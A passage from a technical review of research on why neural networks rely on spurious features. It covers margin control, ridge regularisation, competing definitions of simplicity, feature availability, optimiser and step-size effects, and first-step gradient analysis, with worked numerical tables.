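With λ = 0.1, this is lowest at a margin of about 1.18. Pezeshki and colleagues introduced the penalty earlier to counter gradient starvation, in which a feature learned early makes the model learn others more slowly.

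Spectral decoupling improved worst-group accuracy on three of the standard benchmarks, whether or not Puli and colleagues used validation-set group labels to tune the training settings.

| Dataset | ERM, tuned with groups | Penalty, tuned with groups | ERM, no groups | Penalty, no groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 80.5% | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 81.4% | 57.5% | 70.3% |
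| CivilComments | 60.1% | 69.9% | 60.7% | 67.8% |

Each figure is an average over only two runs, and ERM's 72.8% on CelebA has a standard deviation of 9.4 points. But all four margin-control losses beat ERM on all three datasets in both settings.

Ordinary training settings can have a similar effect. ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA varied by more than 20 points depending on the step size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The best run used larger values of both, and its majority and minority losses were similar, at about 0.4. Puli and colleagues suggest that the large values kept the margins from growing. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also links large step sizes to robustness and analyzes the gradients from misclassified minority examples.

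### Reliance that survives margin control

The proof for equal margins assumes that the core feature has exactly the same strength in every example. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks trained on data that vary more. Their data form clusters, such as landbirds on land and landbirds on water, and examples scatter around the centre of each cluster. Cluster k contains a share π_k of the data and has its centre at μ_k. If the centres are at right angles to one another, a network trained with squared loss gives the direction of cluster k a weight of size

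π_k‖μ_k‖ / (V + π_k‖μ_k‖²)

where V is the average variance within clusters. If V is close to zero, π_k cancels and the size of a cluster does not affect its weight. Otherwise, larger clusters get larger weights. For example, let all centres have length 1, with shares of 47.5% for each majority cluster and 2.5% for each minority cluster. At V = 0.001 a majority direction gets 1.04 times the weight of a minority direction, but at V = 0.1 it gets 4.1 times the weight.

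Lim and colleagues show that as the penalty in spectral decoupling becomes very strong, the relative weights converge to those from squared loss. A network trained with strong margin control therefore relies on the spurious feature as much as it would under squared loss. The decision boundary behaved the same way in two-dimensional tests with a small nonlinear network. It depended on the sizes of the clusters only when their variance was large, and under a strong penalty it matched the boundary from squared loss. Lim and colleagues conclude that the preference for large margins is not the only cause of reliance on spurious features.

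The earlier example with hard and easy inputs shows how the two causes differ. Here there are 1,000 training examples at p = 0.95, and 20 of them are hard. Least squares, which minimises the average squared difference between output and label, represents very strong margin control.

| Hard examples in the minority | w_s/w_c at maximum margin | w_s/w_c with least squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.060 |
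| 1 | 0 | 0.053 |

When the minority has no hard examples, margin control removes most of the reliance on the spurious feature, and the classifier gets hard minority examples right at test time. But a small reliance remains even when the minority has a proportional share of hard examples, because the spurious feature helps raise the low outputs on the hard majority examples. More data of the same kind would not remove this reliance.

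The results of Puli and colleagues and of Lim and colleagues are therefore compatible. It is less clear how much reliance on the spurious feature remains in real networks. The formula for perpendicular centres assumes that landbirds on land and landbirds on water have no direction in common, so it leaves out a shared core feature. Lim and colleagues also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, where "shortcut labels" matched the directions that the network learns fastest better than the true labels did. But they constructed the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the close match between those labels and its test predictions is not independent evidence.

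### Regularisation and simplicity in regression

Squared loss also lets us calculate the reliance on spurious features exactly. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus λ times the squared length of the weight vector. The label is a linear function of d core features plus noise, and the input also contains d spurious features correlated with the core ones. To measure reliance, they replace the core features of an input with those of an unrelated one, like putting a truck in front of the blue background from a picture of a boat. The covariance C between the model's output on this hybrid and the original label is zero if the model ignores the spurious features.

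Without regularisation, C is zero on average whenever there is enough data for the regression to have a unique solution. With regularisation, and when n and d are both large, it is close to

C(λ) = θᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ P Σ θ

Here θ is the vector of true weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and P keeps only the spurious features. The number τ is the effective regularisation strength, defined by 1 − λ/τ = (1/n) · tr[(Σ + τI)⁻¹ Σ]. It grows with λ and is close to λ when there is plenty of data.

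With one core feature and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, the correlation between them is a = 2p − 1. The formula becomes C = a²τ/((1 + τ)² − a²), and the ratio of the weights is w_s/w_c = aτ/(1 + τ − a²). The values at p = 0.95 are as follows.

| τ | w_c | w_s | w_s/w_c | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
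| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

The penalty is smaller when correlated features share weight, because two weights of 0.5 have half the squared length of a single weight of 1. C eventually falls only because the penalty shrinks the whole output. The relative weight of the spurious feature, w_s/w_c, keeps rising towards the correlation strength, here 0.9. At p = 0.75 and τ = 0.1, this ratio is only 0.06.

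Bombari and Mondelli call a spurious feature simple when its variance lies mostly in a few directions, so that its covariance matrix has a large top eigenvalue. A uniform blue background is an example. In the two-feature case at τ = 0.1, raising the variance of the spurious feature from 1 to 10 increases the ratio of its contribution to the core feature's from 0.31 to 0.45. They tested the effect of simplicity on boats and trucks from CIFAR-10 by whitening the backgrounds, which spreads their variance more evenly over all directions. More whitening reduced reliance on the background but raised the error on ordinary test images, where the background is a helpful cue. They also prove, under conditions that include having enough data, that the λ with the lowest ordinary test error lies in a range where C is positive and still rising, so tuning λ for ordinary accuracy selects a model that relies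 on the spurious feature.

This seems to conflict with the benefits of weight decay on CelebA and with Nagarajan and colleagues' suggestion to use it against statistical skew, but weight decay acts differently under the two losses. With logistic loss on separable data, the weights grow without limit unless something restrains them, and weight decay speeds up convergence to the maximum-margin direction. Least squares has a finite solution that already ignores the spurious feature on average, so a penalty can only add reliance on that feature. On the training data of Puli and colleagues, for example, unregularised least squares would put all the weight on the core feature, because that feature equals the label exactly and there are more examples than weights.

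Overparameterisation can have the same effect as a ridge penalty. Bombari and Mondelli prove this for random-feature models, which pass the input through a fixed random layer with N units and train only the output weights. If N is much larger than n, the model behaves like ridge regression on the original inputs with a penalty of

λ_eff = (2d/n) · (μ̃²/μ₁²) + 2dλ/(μ₁²N)

where μ₁ measures the linear part of the activation function (the nonlinear function that each unit applies) and μ̃ the rest. The first term stays positive even at λ = 0. In a simulation with d = 400, n = 2,000 and no explicit penalty, the effective penalty was about 0.05 for the tanh function and the model relied on the spurious features. For a nearly linear activation function it was about 0.005, and the reliance almost vanished. A two-layer neural network trained on coloured digits, and another trained on boats and trucks,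 also kept a significant reliance with little or no regularisation.

Most of these proofs concern linear models or networks that behave like them. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) extends the theory to a two-layer nonlinear network and proves that the spurious feature dominates when the correlation is at its maximum. The core feature in this task is whether two binary inputs differ, which no linear classifier can compute, while the spurious feature is linear. The two features therefore also differ in complexity, unlike those in the linear tasks.

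## What makes one feature easier to learn than another

Skew and regularisation can make a network rely on a spurious feature that is no simpler than the core feature. In photographs, the two features usually differ in complexity as well. A patch of blue is often enough to identify water, but telling a waterbird from a landbird takes finer detail. Researchers call the tendency of trained networks to favour the simpler feature "simplicity bias", but they define "simple" in at least five ways, which sometimes conflict.

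### Competing definitions of simplicity

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's complexity as the smallest number of linear pieces that a piecewise linear classifier needs for the best accuracy possible with that feature. If all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, a pattern called a 5-slab, the classifier needs four. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Kalimeris, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) found that stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the version that uses small random batches) starts by learning an essentially linear classifier and adds complexity later. The paper left open which measure of complexity grows.

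Another definition uses frequency. Fourier analysis breaks a function into waves, and the output of a low-frequency function changes slowly as the input changes. Rahaman and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks learn the low-frequency components first, according to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025). In this "spectral bias", frequency describes the function that maps images to labels, not how fine the details in the images are.

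A third definition is based on the data instead of the function. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) conjecture that networks first separate classes by low-order statistics and later by higher-order ones. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) explains this order using Refinetti et al.'s series expansion of the activation function. The first term contains only the difference between the class means, the variances come next, and statistics beyond means and variances enter at third order.

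Belrose and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested whether networks learn low-order statistics first. They used artificial data that matched the low-order statistics of the training set but were otherwise as random as possible. Networks classified these data well early in training but not later. When they edited images of one class to have the low-order statistics of another, networks early in training classified the images as the other class. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports that diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise, also learn low-order statistics first.

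For binary inputs, complexity can mean the degree of the polynomial that computes the label. With bits coded as ±1, the label in the XOR task is a product of two bits, so it has degree 2, while the parity of 20 bits (whether the number of ones is odd) has degree 20. The fifth definition is description length, the number of bits needed to write the function down. Its ideal form is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function.

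These definitions can give very different results for the same feature, such as parity. A program can compute the parity of 20 bits by multiplying them together, so its description is very short. But parity's degree here is 20, and if the bits are random, the two classes have identical statistics at every order below 20.

Definitions based on the function can also conflict with those based on the data. Suppose that the negative examples of a feature lie at 0 and the positive ones at −1 or +1. The boundary needs two thresholds, however the positive examples are split between those points. If they are split evenly, both classes have a mean of 0 and differ only in variance. If 95% of them lie at +1, their mean is 0.9, and a single threshold at 0.5 classifies 97.5% of a balanced dataset correctly. The feature is then much easier to learn approximately, although its boundary is unchanged.

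The definitions also differ on how much scale matters. Multiplying a feature by ten changes neither the number of pieces nor the degree, and barely changes the description length. But it moves the classes ten times further apart, so a function that varies ten times more slowly can separate them. The larger feature is therefore simpler by the frequency definition.

### Digits joined to photographs

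Comparing features also requires defining them. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that no general and rigorous definition exists, which is why earlier studies relied on partly artificial datasets. The best-known example is the MNIST-CIFAR dataset of Shah and colleagues, in which each image joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10. Images in one class pair a 0 with a car, and images in the other pair a 1 with a truck. The digit and the photograph each predict the label correctly in all 50,000 training images, so a network could use either or both.

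To find out which half of each image the networks used, Shah and colleagues replaced one half at a time with the same half of a random test image. Replacing the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while replacing the photographs left their outputs essentially unchanged. The predictions therefore depended only on the digit. This test does not show what the networks' representations contained, which a later reanalysis examined.

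The networks behaved the same way on synthetic inputs with 50 coordinates. In one dataset, each coordinate was enough to predict the label perfectly. One coordinate required only a single threshold, while the other 49 were 5-slabs, and the networks used only the one with the single threshold. In another dataset, one coordinate was a 5-slab and the other 49 were 7-slabs. The networks used only the 5-slab, so the feature they rely on does not have to be linear.

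Shah and colleagues then made the linear coordinate uninformative for 10% of the examples, which limited its accuracy to 95%. Each slab alone still allowed 100% accuracy, but the networks continued to rely only on the linear coordinate. The log-odds rule cannot explain this, because it would give more weight to the more reliable slabs. A preference for large margins cannot explain it either, because a boundary that combined all the features would have a larger margin. Neither ensembles, which combine several networks, nor adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed inputs, removed the bias.

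The synthetic results support counting linear pieces as a measure of simplicity, at least when the features are otherwise similar. MNIST-CIFAR is less informative about which definition is right, because several definitions would rank the digit as simpler. Zeros and ones vary less than photographs of cars and trucks, and they stand out from a black background.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that natural data usually mix. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They generate data in which they can set each property independently.

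Each example starts with a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, z_s for the spurious feature and z_c for the core feature. Within each class, both numbers follow a normal distribution with variance 1, centred at yμ_s and yμ_c. The sign of z_s matches the label with probability p, which determines μ_s:

p = ½ · [1 + erf(μ_s/√2)]

Here erf is the error function, which gives areas under the normal curve. For the core feature, q and μ_c are related in the same way. When p = 0.85, the centre μ_s is 1.04, and when q = 0.90, the centre μ_c is 1.28.

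The network does not see z_s and z_c directly. Its input is a vector of 100 numbers:

x = a_s · z_s · u_s + a_c · z_c · u_c

where u_s and u_c are random directions of length 1, and a_s and a_c are amplitudes. Raising a_s makes the spurious feature more available without changing p. A second way to change availability is nesting, in which a feature passes through a fixed random network before it enters the input. More layers make the feature harder to recover.

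To measure reliance, Hermann and colleagues test a trained model on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c. If ŷ is the model's prediction, coded as ±1, their measure is equivalent to

R = |average of ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ · sign(z_c)|

A model that uses only the spurious feature has R = 1, and one that uses only the core feature has R = −1. The shortcut bias is the model's R minus the R of a statistically optimal classifier.

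A model has to be compared with an optimal classifier because using the spurious feature can be correct. In most of the experiments, z_s and z_c have a correlation of 0.6 within each class, so the optimal weights are proportional to μ_s − 0.6μ_c and μ_c − 0.6μ_s. At p = 0.85 and q = 0.90, these are 0.27 for the spurious feature and 0.66 for the core feature, which gives an R of about −0.67. A model with a positive shortcut bias therefore uses the spurious feature more than it should, but not necessarily more than the core feature.

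Hermann and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on 3,200 examples, keeping q at 0.90. When both features were equally predictive, the network favoured the one with the larger amplitude. If the spurious feature's amplitude was large enough, the network favoured it even when p was below 0.90. At p = 0.85 and an amplitude ratio of 64, the bias was larger in deeper networks. Networks were also biased towards a shallowly nested feature over a deeply nested one.

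Linear networks were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units, either ReLU (which output zero for negative inputs) or tanh, was enough to produce a clear bias. A linear model that minimises squared error can cancel any change in amplitude by adjusting its weights, so its predictions need not depend on scale. This is consistent with the earlier result that unregularised least squares ignores the spurious feature on average.

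Their theory approximates very wide two-layer networks by kernel regression, a method that predicts from weighted similarities between inputs. It measures how much the predictor changes when the amplitude of one feature changes. In a linear network the sensitivity is the same for both features. In a ReLU network, the larger sensitivity belongs to the feature with the larger product of amplitude and centre:

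a_s · μ_s > a_c · μ_c

Greater availability can therefore compensate for lower predictivity. At q = 0.90, the theory predicts that training favours a spurious feature with p = 0.85 once its amplitude is 1.24 times that of the core feature. The required ratio rises to 1.9 at p = 0.75 and 5.1 at p = 0.60.

These thresholds are a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size. The derivation assumes that examples lie close to the centre of their class, and it replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. The two sensitivities also don't differ until the ninth derivative, so the theorem does not show that the bias is large. The evidence for its size comes from the trained networks.

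### Availability in images

Hermann and colleagues next drew each hidden number as a coloured shape, a circle for the spurious feature and a square for the core one. Each shape's colour encoded the number, and its area set the feature's availability. When the circle was larger than the square, a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, relied too much on the circle, even when the circle was less predictive. Backgrounds in photographs may have the same advantage, because they usually cover more of the image than the bird does.

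An experiment on Waterbirds kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell on images where they disagreed. The accuracy of an optimal classifier given both features would have changed far less. A version of CelebA gave a similar result with "attractive" as the label and smiling as the other feature.

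They then changed the backgrounds directly while holding their predictivity fixed. Accuracy on images with conflicting backgrounds improved when they

- enlarged the bird, which left less room for the background;
- removed patches of the background;
- turned the background grey;
- blurred it by removing its high spatial frequencies;
- added noise to it.

Training only the last layer of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet produced similar effects. Enlarging the bird is the most ambiguous of these changes because it also makes the bird easier to see. The others leave the bird unaltered, so they are stronger evidence that the availability of the background matters.

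The optimal classifier is an imperfect comparison, however, because it is given which bird and which background each image contains, while the ResNet-18 had to learn to recognise both from only 1,200 training images. Some of the ResNet-18's excess reliance on the background may arise because learning to recognise birds takes many images.

### Simplicity as the cost of a description

The number of training examples is central to Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as a problem of sending the training labels in as few bits as possible to someone who already has the images. The sender first describes a prediction rule and then encodes the labels with its help. A rule f that takes L(f) bits to describe and leaves an average of h(f) bits per label has a total cost for N examples of

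L(f) + N · h(f)

An ideal learner chooses the rule with the lowest total. It moves from a simple rule to a complex one when the saving on the labels exceeds the extra cost of the description:

N · (h_simple − h_complex) > L_complex − L_simple

Given a rule that is right with probability p, encoding each label takes an average of −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 bits at p = 1.

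In an invented example, a learner chooses among three rules. Colour takes 50 bits to describe and predicts the label 75% of the time, so encoding each label takes another 0.811 bits. Digit shape takes 2,000 bits to describe and is right 85% of the time, so each label takes another 0.610 bits. A complex cue specific to the training environments takes 20,000 bits to describe and is always right in training. The total number of bits for each rule is as follows.

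| Training examples | Colour | Digit shape | Complex cue | Cheapest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 861 | 2,610 | 20,000 | Colour |
| 20,000 | 16,276 | 14,197 | 20,000 | Digit shape |
| 100,000 | 81,178 | 62,984 | 20,000 | Complex cue |

The preferred rule switches from the colour to the digit at about 9,700 examples, and from the digit to the complex cue at about 29,500. More data therefore removes the shortcut at first but later favours an unreliable cue. If the colour is right 80% of the time, the first switch moves to about 17,400 examples. Above about 82%, the digit is never the preferred rule. The same reasoning explains why more data did not help on the original ColoredMNIST, where the colour was simpler and more predictive than the digit.

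Nobody can compute the shortest description of a neural network, so Marty and colleagues estimate it from the speed of learning. They shuffle every feature except one, train networks on more and more examples, and add up how much worse the networks trained on fewer examples encode new labels than the final network. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

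Experiments on coloured handwritten digits tested the account, using a network with two hidden layers. In the first experiment, the digit always gave the correct label and the colour matched that label 75% of the time. Networks relied on the colour when the training set was small and on the digit when it was large.

In the second experiment, the digit predicted the label correctly 85% of the time, and colour alone carried no information about it. The images came from two environments, and the relation between colour and label was reversed from one to the other. Each image also had a watermark, drawn from 50 random patterns specific to its environment, so a network that had memorised all 100 patterns could combine watermark and colour to predict every label. Networks relied on the digit most at intermediate training set sizes, and with larger sets they relied on the watermark instead.

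The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across different noise levels and numbers of watermarks. The networks switched to the digit earlier when colour was less predictive, and switched away from the digit later when there were more watermarks. They switched gradually in both cases. The theory predicts a sudden switch because each of its candidate rules uses a separate set of features, whereas a real network can combine several sets.

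The close agreement supports the trade-off between the two costs, but it does not explain why a feature is simple. The estimated description length comes from training the same kind of network on each feature separately. The theory therefore uses how quickly networks learn each feature alone to predict what happens when features compete. It could not have predicted from the images alone that colour would be easier to learn than digit shape. The experiments also use only small networks, because each estimate requires many training runs.

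This estimate depends on the learner, so training choices can change which features are simple. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description needed for core features, since the network's weights already contain part of it. The network could then switch to core features with less data.

### The choice of optimiser

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, can also change which feature a network uses. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that the developers of the language model DeepSeek-V4 used. SGD takes larger steps in directions with larger gradients. Muon splits the update to each weight matrix into independent directions and takes steps of about the same size in all of them.

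The effect is easiest to calculate in a two-layer linear network with small starting weights. SGD learns the directions in the data one after another, strongest first, and a direction of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s. A simplified version of Muon learns all directions at the same speed and finishes the weaker ones first, taking time proportional to √s for each. A direction a quarter as strong as another takes SGD four times as long to learn and takes the simplified Muon half as long.

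Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in convolutional networks trained on MNIST. They added one bright pixel to each training image, whose position revealed the digit. The pixel and the handwritten digit both predicted the label perfectly. They tested the networks on images without the pixel and on images where it indicated the wrong digit.

At a pixel intensity of 1, the network trained with SGD relied on the handwriting for much longer and still favoured it at the end of training. The network trained with Muon began to use the pixel earlier and ended up favouring it. Dragutinović and colleagues also varied the pixel's intensity and measured accuracy on images without the pixel. SGD reached the higher peak accuracy when the training pixel was faint, and Muon when it was bright. They attribute this to SGD first learning whichever feature is stronger, while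 Muon learns both at once. In their account, learning both at once helps when the spurious feature is stronger than the other feature and hurts when it is weaker.

SGD learned to recognise handwriting before it learned to read one pixel per class, even though the pixel rule is simpler. This result is hard to reconcile with a definition of simplicity based on the shape of the decision boundary. It is more consistent with availability, because a digit covers many pixels and the added cue covers only one. The peak accuracies come from the best point in training, and identifying that point requires test images without the spurious feature.

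### Large step sizes

The step size η, or learning rate, affects how much a network relies on spurious features, even when the optimiser stays the same. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* compares networks trained with a range of step sizes, in most cases until they fitted every training example. The datasets included coloured digits with p = 0.975 and a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR with p = 0.90. Larger steps led to higher accuracy on test data without the spurious correlation, up to the point where training became unstable. The same pattern held for worst-group accuracy on CelebA with a pretrained vision transformer, an image network with a different design.

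In the proposed mechanism, the network has already learned the spurious feature and therefore misclassifies the minority examples. Large steps make its outputs grow quickly, which increases its confidence in these mistakes. For example, suppose p = 0.975, every majority example has margin k, and every minority example has margin −k. The minority contributes 10% of the total logistic loss at k = 1 but 95% at k = 5. Its examples then dominate the gradient, as if they had been given more weight in the loss, and push the network away from the spurious feature. With small steps, the network can keep the spurious feature and memorise the minority examples.

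Accuracy on test data without the spurious correlation was strongly correlated with the minority examples' peak share of the loss during training, which supports this mechanism. But the step size may affect both quantities in other ways, so this relationship does not establish the cause.

Puli and colleagues instead attributed the benefit of large step sizes and weight decay on CelebA to small margins. Each explanation could hold at a different stage of training, if outputs grow quickly at first and margins stay small at the end.

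### Simple patterns or frequent ones

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that networks' apparent bias towards simplicity is a bias towards patterns that are common in the training data. Patterns that low frequencies and low-order statistics describe well may be more common in nature, or more common in data because of how people collect it. Networks would then learn such patterns first because they appear most often in training. In language models, for example, the two explanations are hard to separate. Early in training, the models' predictions follow the frequencies of single words, then word pairs, then triples. Single words have simpler statistics than triples, but any particular word is also at least as common as any triple that contains it.

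Each MNIST-CIFAR image combines a handwritten digit with a photograph, and both indicate the label in every image. But handwritten zeros resemble one another more than cars do, so the pixel patterns that make up a zero recur more often. This could be why the digit is easier to learn.

The amplitude experiments of Hermann and colleagues are harder to explain by frequency. When p and q are equal, the spurious and core features have the same distribution apart from their scale, so neither is more common. Nonlinear networks still favoured the larger feature. Lai and Jin also describe work by Teney and colleagues, who found a bias towards simple functions in untrained networks with random weights and attribute it to the architecture, including activation functions such as ReLU.

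These results show that frequency cannot be the only reason one feature is easier to learn than another. They do not measure how much frequency contributes in natural data, where common patterns are often also simple and available.

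## How a stronger correlation speeds up learning of the spurious feature

How quickly a network learns a feature depends on the feature's correlation with the label, as well as its size, complexity and frequency. For a spurious feature, the correlation's effect appears in the first step of gradient descent.

### The first step

In the two-input task described earlier, let the core feature be b_c·y and the spurious feature be b_s·a, where b_c and b_s are their sizes. The cue a equals the label y on a fraction p of the examples. A linear classifier outputs w_c·b_c·y + w_s·b_s·a, and its weights w_c and w_s both start at zero.

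The slope of the logistic loss at margin m is −1/(1 + e^m), which is −1/2 for every example at the start. Each example therefore pushes each weight by half the label times the corresponding input. For the core feature, the label times the input is always b_c. For the spurious feature, it is b_s on majority examples and −b_s on minority examples, which averages to b_s(2p − 1). After one step of size η, the weights are

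w_c = (η/2) · b_c

w_s = (η/2) · b_s(2p − 1)

A higher p makes the spurious weight grow faster but doesn't change the first step of the core weight. Learning of the core feature slows only later, once the network has begun to rely on the spurious one.

Qiu and colleagues prove a result that helps explain the factor 2p − 1. Their training data are equivalent to a mixture in which the cue always agrees with the label in a fraction 2p − 1 of the examples and is random in the rest. At p = 0.95, the cue always agrees in 90% of the examples and agrees by chance in half of the other 10%. The random examples push the spurious weight equally in both directions, so only the 90% have a net effect on it.

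The spurious weight leads when b_s(2p − 1) exceeds b_c. With b_c = 1 and b_s = 1.5, this happens when p is above 0.83. If the two features have the same size, it never happens below p = 1. Even a strongly correlated spurious feature must therefore be larger than a core feature that is always right to get ahead of it.

Each feature contributes its weight times its size to the output. The weight after one step is also proportional to the feature's size, so the contribution grows with the square of the size. The core feature adds (η/2)·b_c² to every margin. The spurious feature adds (η/2)·b_s²(2p − 1) to margins in the majority and subtracts the same amount in the minority. For b_c = 1 and b_s = 1.5, the values after one step, in multiples of η, are as follows.

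| p | w_c | w_s | Majority margin | Minority margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 1.06 | −0.06 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.29 | −0.29 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.51 | −0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 1.60 | −0.60 |

The minority margin becomes negative above p = 0.72. Between 0.72 and 0.83, the spurious weight is still the smaller of the two weights, but the classifier gets the minority examples wrong.

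### Rising loss on the minority

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a similar result for extremely wide neural networks. In these networks, a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel describes how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. Fazla and Hashemi assume that separate parts of the network process the two features, and that the kernel between two examples is β_c·y·y′ for the core part and β_s·a·a′ for the spurious part, where β_c and β_s are the features' strengths. The core part of the output then starts to grow at a rate of β_c/2, and the spurious part at β_s(2p − 1)/2.

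They prove that if β_s(2p − 1) > β_c, there is an initial period when the loss at the expected margin is below log 2 (0.69, its starting value) for every majority example and above it for every minority example. The theorem does not give the length of this period. In the two-number example at p = 0.95, the minority loss climbs to about 1.0, then falls as the majority's share of the gradient shrinks.

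Fazla and Hashemi also trained a linear model on the two-number input, varying p and the ratio b_s/b_c, and recorded the highest loss on any minority example. They report that the behaviour changes where b_s(2p − 1) crosses b_c. But for this input, the strengths in the theorem are b_c² and b_s², because the kernel multiplies two inputs together. When b_s/b_c is 1.5, the minority loss should therefore start to rise at p = 0.72, rather than at the 0.83 their boundary gives. The experiment supports the general trade-off between size and correlation better than it supports the exact boundary.

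In a second version of the theory, feature strengths vary between examples, which explains why the network may learn some minority examples from the start. Suppose the average sizes are still 1 for the bird feature and 1.5 for the background feature, and p = 0.85. The loss on a minority image with a typical background then rises unless its bird feature is at least 1.6 times the average size. If the background feature's size is only 0.9, an average bird feature is enough to make the loss fall.

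Evidence from real images comes from Fazla and Hashemi, who trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and tracked its average output for landbirds on land, using the full images, the birds alone and the backgrounds alone. The output for the backgrounds converged much faster than the output for the birds. However, cut-out birds and empty backgrounds don't look like the training images, so this comparison has the same weakness that Kirichenko and colleagues found in tests with blanked-out features.

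The early split in losses also affects methods that use training loss to judge an example's difficulty. A common bird on an unusual background can appear harder than an unusual bird on a common one. Fazla and Hashemi therefore score the difficulty of the two features separately when they select training data.

### When the core feature is sometimes wrong

Chen and colleagues analyse data in which neither feature is always right. Each input has two patches, one containing only random noise and the other containing both features:

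x₁ = y · R(α) · v₁ + y · R(β) · v₂

Here v₁ (for the core feature) and v₂ (for the spurious feature) are perpendicular unit vectors, and R(δ) is −1 with probability δ and +1 otherwise. The core feature therefore agrees with the label at rate q = 1 − α in every environment, while the spurious feature agrees at rate p = 1 − β, which varies between environments.

Their network is convolutional and has two layers. It applies the same filters to both patches and adds up the results with fixed weights, so training changes only the filters. Chen and colleagues measure how well the network has learned each feature by tracking how far the filters have moved along v₁ and v₂.

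Their Theorem 4.1 covers two training environments in which both features are right more than half the time and the average p exceeds q. Given enough data, small starting weights, little noise and a suitable step size, with high probability ERM learns both features, but the spurious one gains more at every step. Chen and colleagues conclude that ERM can fail on new distributions even though it learns the core feature, because it learns the spurious feature faster. The theorem extends to any number of environments.

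ColoredMNIST, with its digit and colour reduced to one bit each, shows how the proof works. The digit is right 75% of the time and the colour 85% on average, so the starting rates are proportional to 2q − 1 = 0.5 and 2p − 1 = 0.7. Let u be the digit's contribution to the output and v the colour's. The proof follows their sum and their difference:

- The sum u + v grows because of images where both cues are right (63.75%) and shrinks because of those where both are wrong (3.75%).
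- The difference v − u grows because of images where only the colour is right (21.25%) and shrinks because of those where only the digit is right (11.25%).

Both quantities start to grow, because the first percentage is larger in each case. As v − u increases, the loss falls on images where only the colour is right and rises on those where only the digit is right. The two effects balance when v − u reaches log(21.25/11.25) = 0.64. If the steps are small enough, v − u approaches this value without overshooting, so the colour's weight grows more than the digit's at every step. The ratio of v to u rises from 1.4 at the start to 1.58 at the end, where the weights match the log-odds rule.

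On the modified ColoredMNIST, where the digit is the better cue, the starting rates are 0.80 for the digit and 0.55 for the colour. The same argument implies that the digit gains more at every step, yet the trained networks relied on the colour more than the optimal predictor would. One possible reason for this mismatch is that v₁ and v₂ have the same length in the model, which therefore leaves out differences in availability. In the two-number example, a colour feature only 1.21 times the size of the digit feature would contribute more to the first step.

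The main theorem also assumes a linear activation function, which makes the network a linear classifier written in a different form, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. For nonlinear activations, they use a result by Hu and colleagues that a wide two-layer network trained with squared loss behaves almost like a linear model early in training. They only outline how to adapt their proof to this result, and the adapted argument covers only the early stage of training and leaves a small error.

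### Correlation and complexity

Each feature in these models is a single number, so one can be easier to learn than the other only if it is larger. Qiu and colleagues instead vary the features' complexity, using inputs made of bits coded as ±1. A function of c core bits gives the label, and a function of s separate bits gives the spurious feature, which agrees with the label at rate p. The remaining bits are irrelevant. If both functions give +1 and −1 equally often, the data meet Nagarajan and colleagues' five constraints for an easy task.

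In the theory, the label is the parity of the core bits, which is their product. For example, if the core bits are +1, −1, −1 and +1, the label is +1. Changing any one bit flips the label, so knowing only three of four random bits doesn't help predict it.

Gradient descent can still detect which bits matter, because a ReLU unit responds to many bits at once. If all its weights start at +1 and its bias is small, the unit is active whenever most of the bits are +1. This majority vote has a weak correlation, ξ_k, with the product of any k bits when k is odd. As a result, the first gradient is slightly different for bits that belong to a parity than for irrelevant bits. When c and s are even, the size of this difference is

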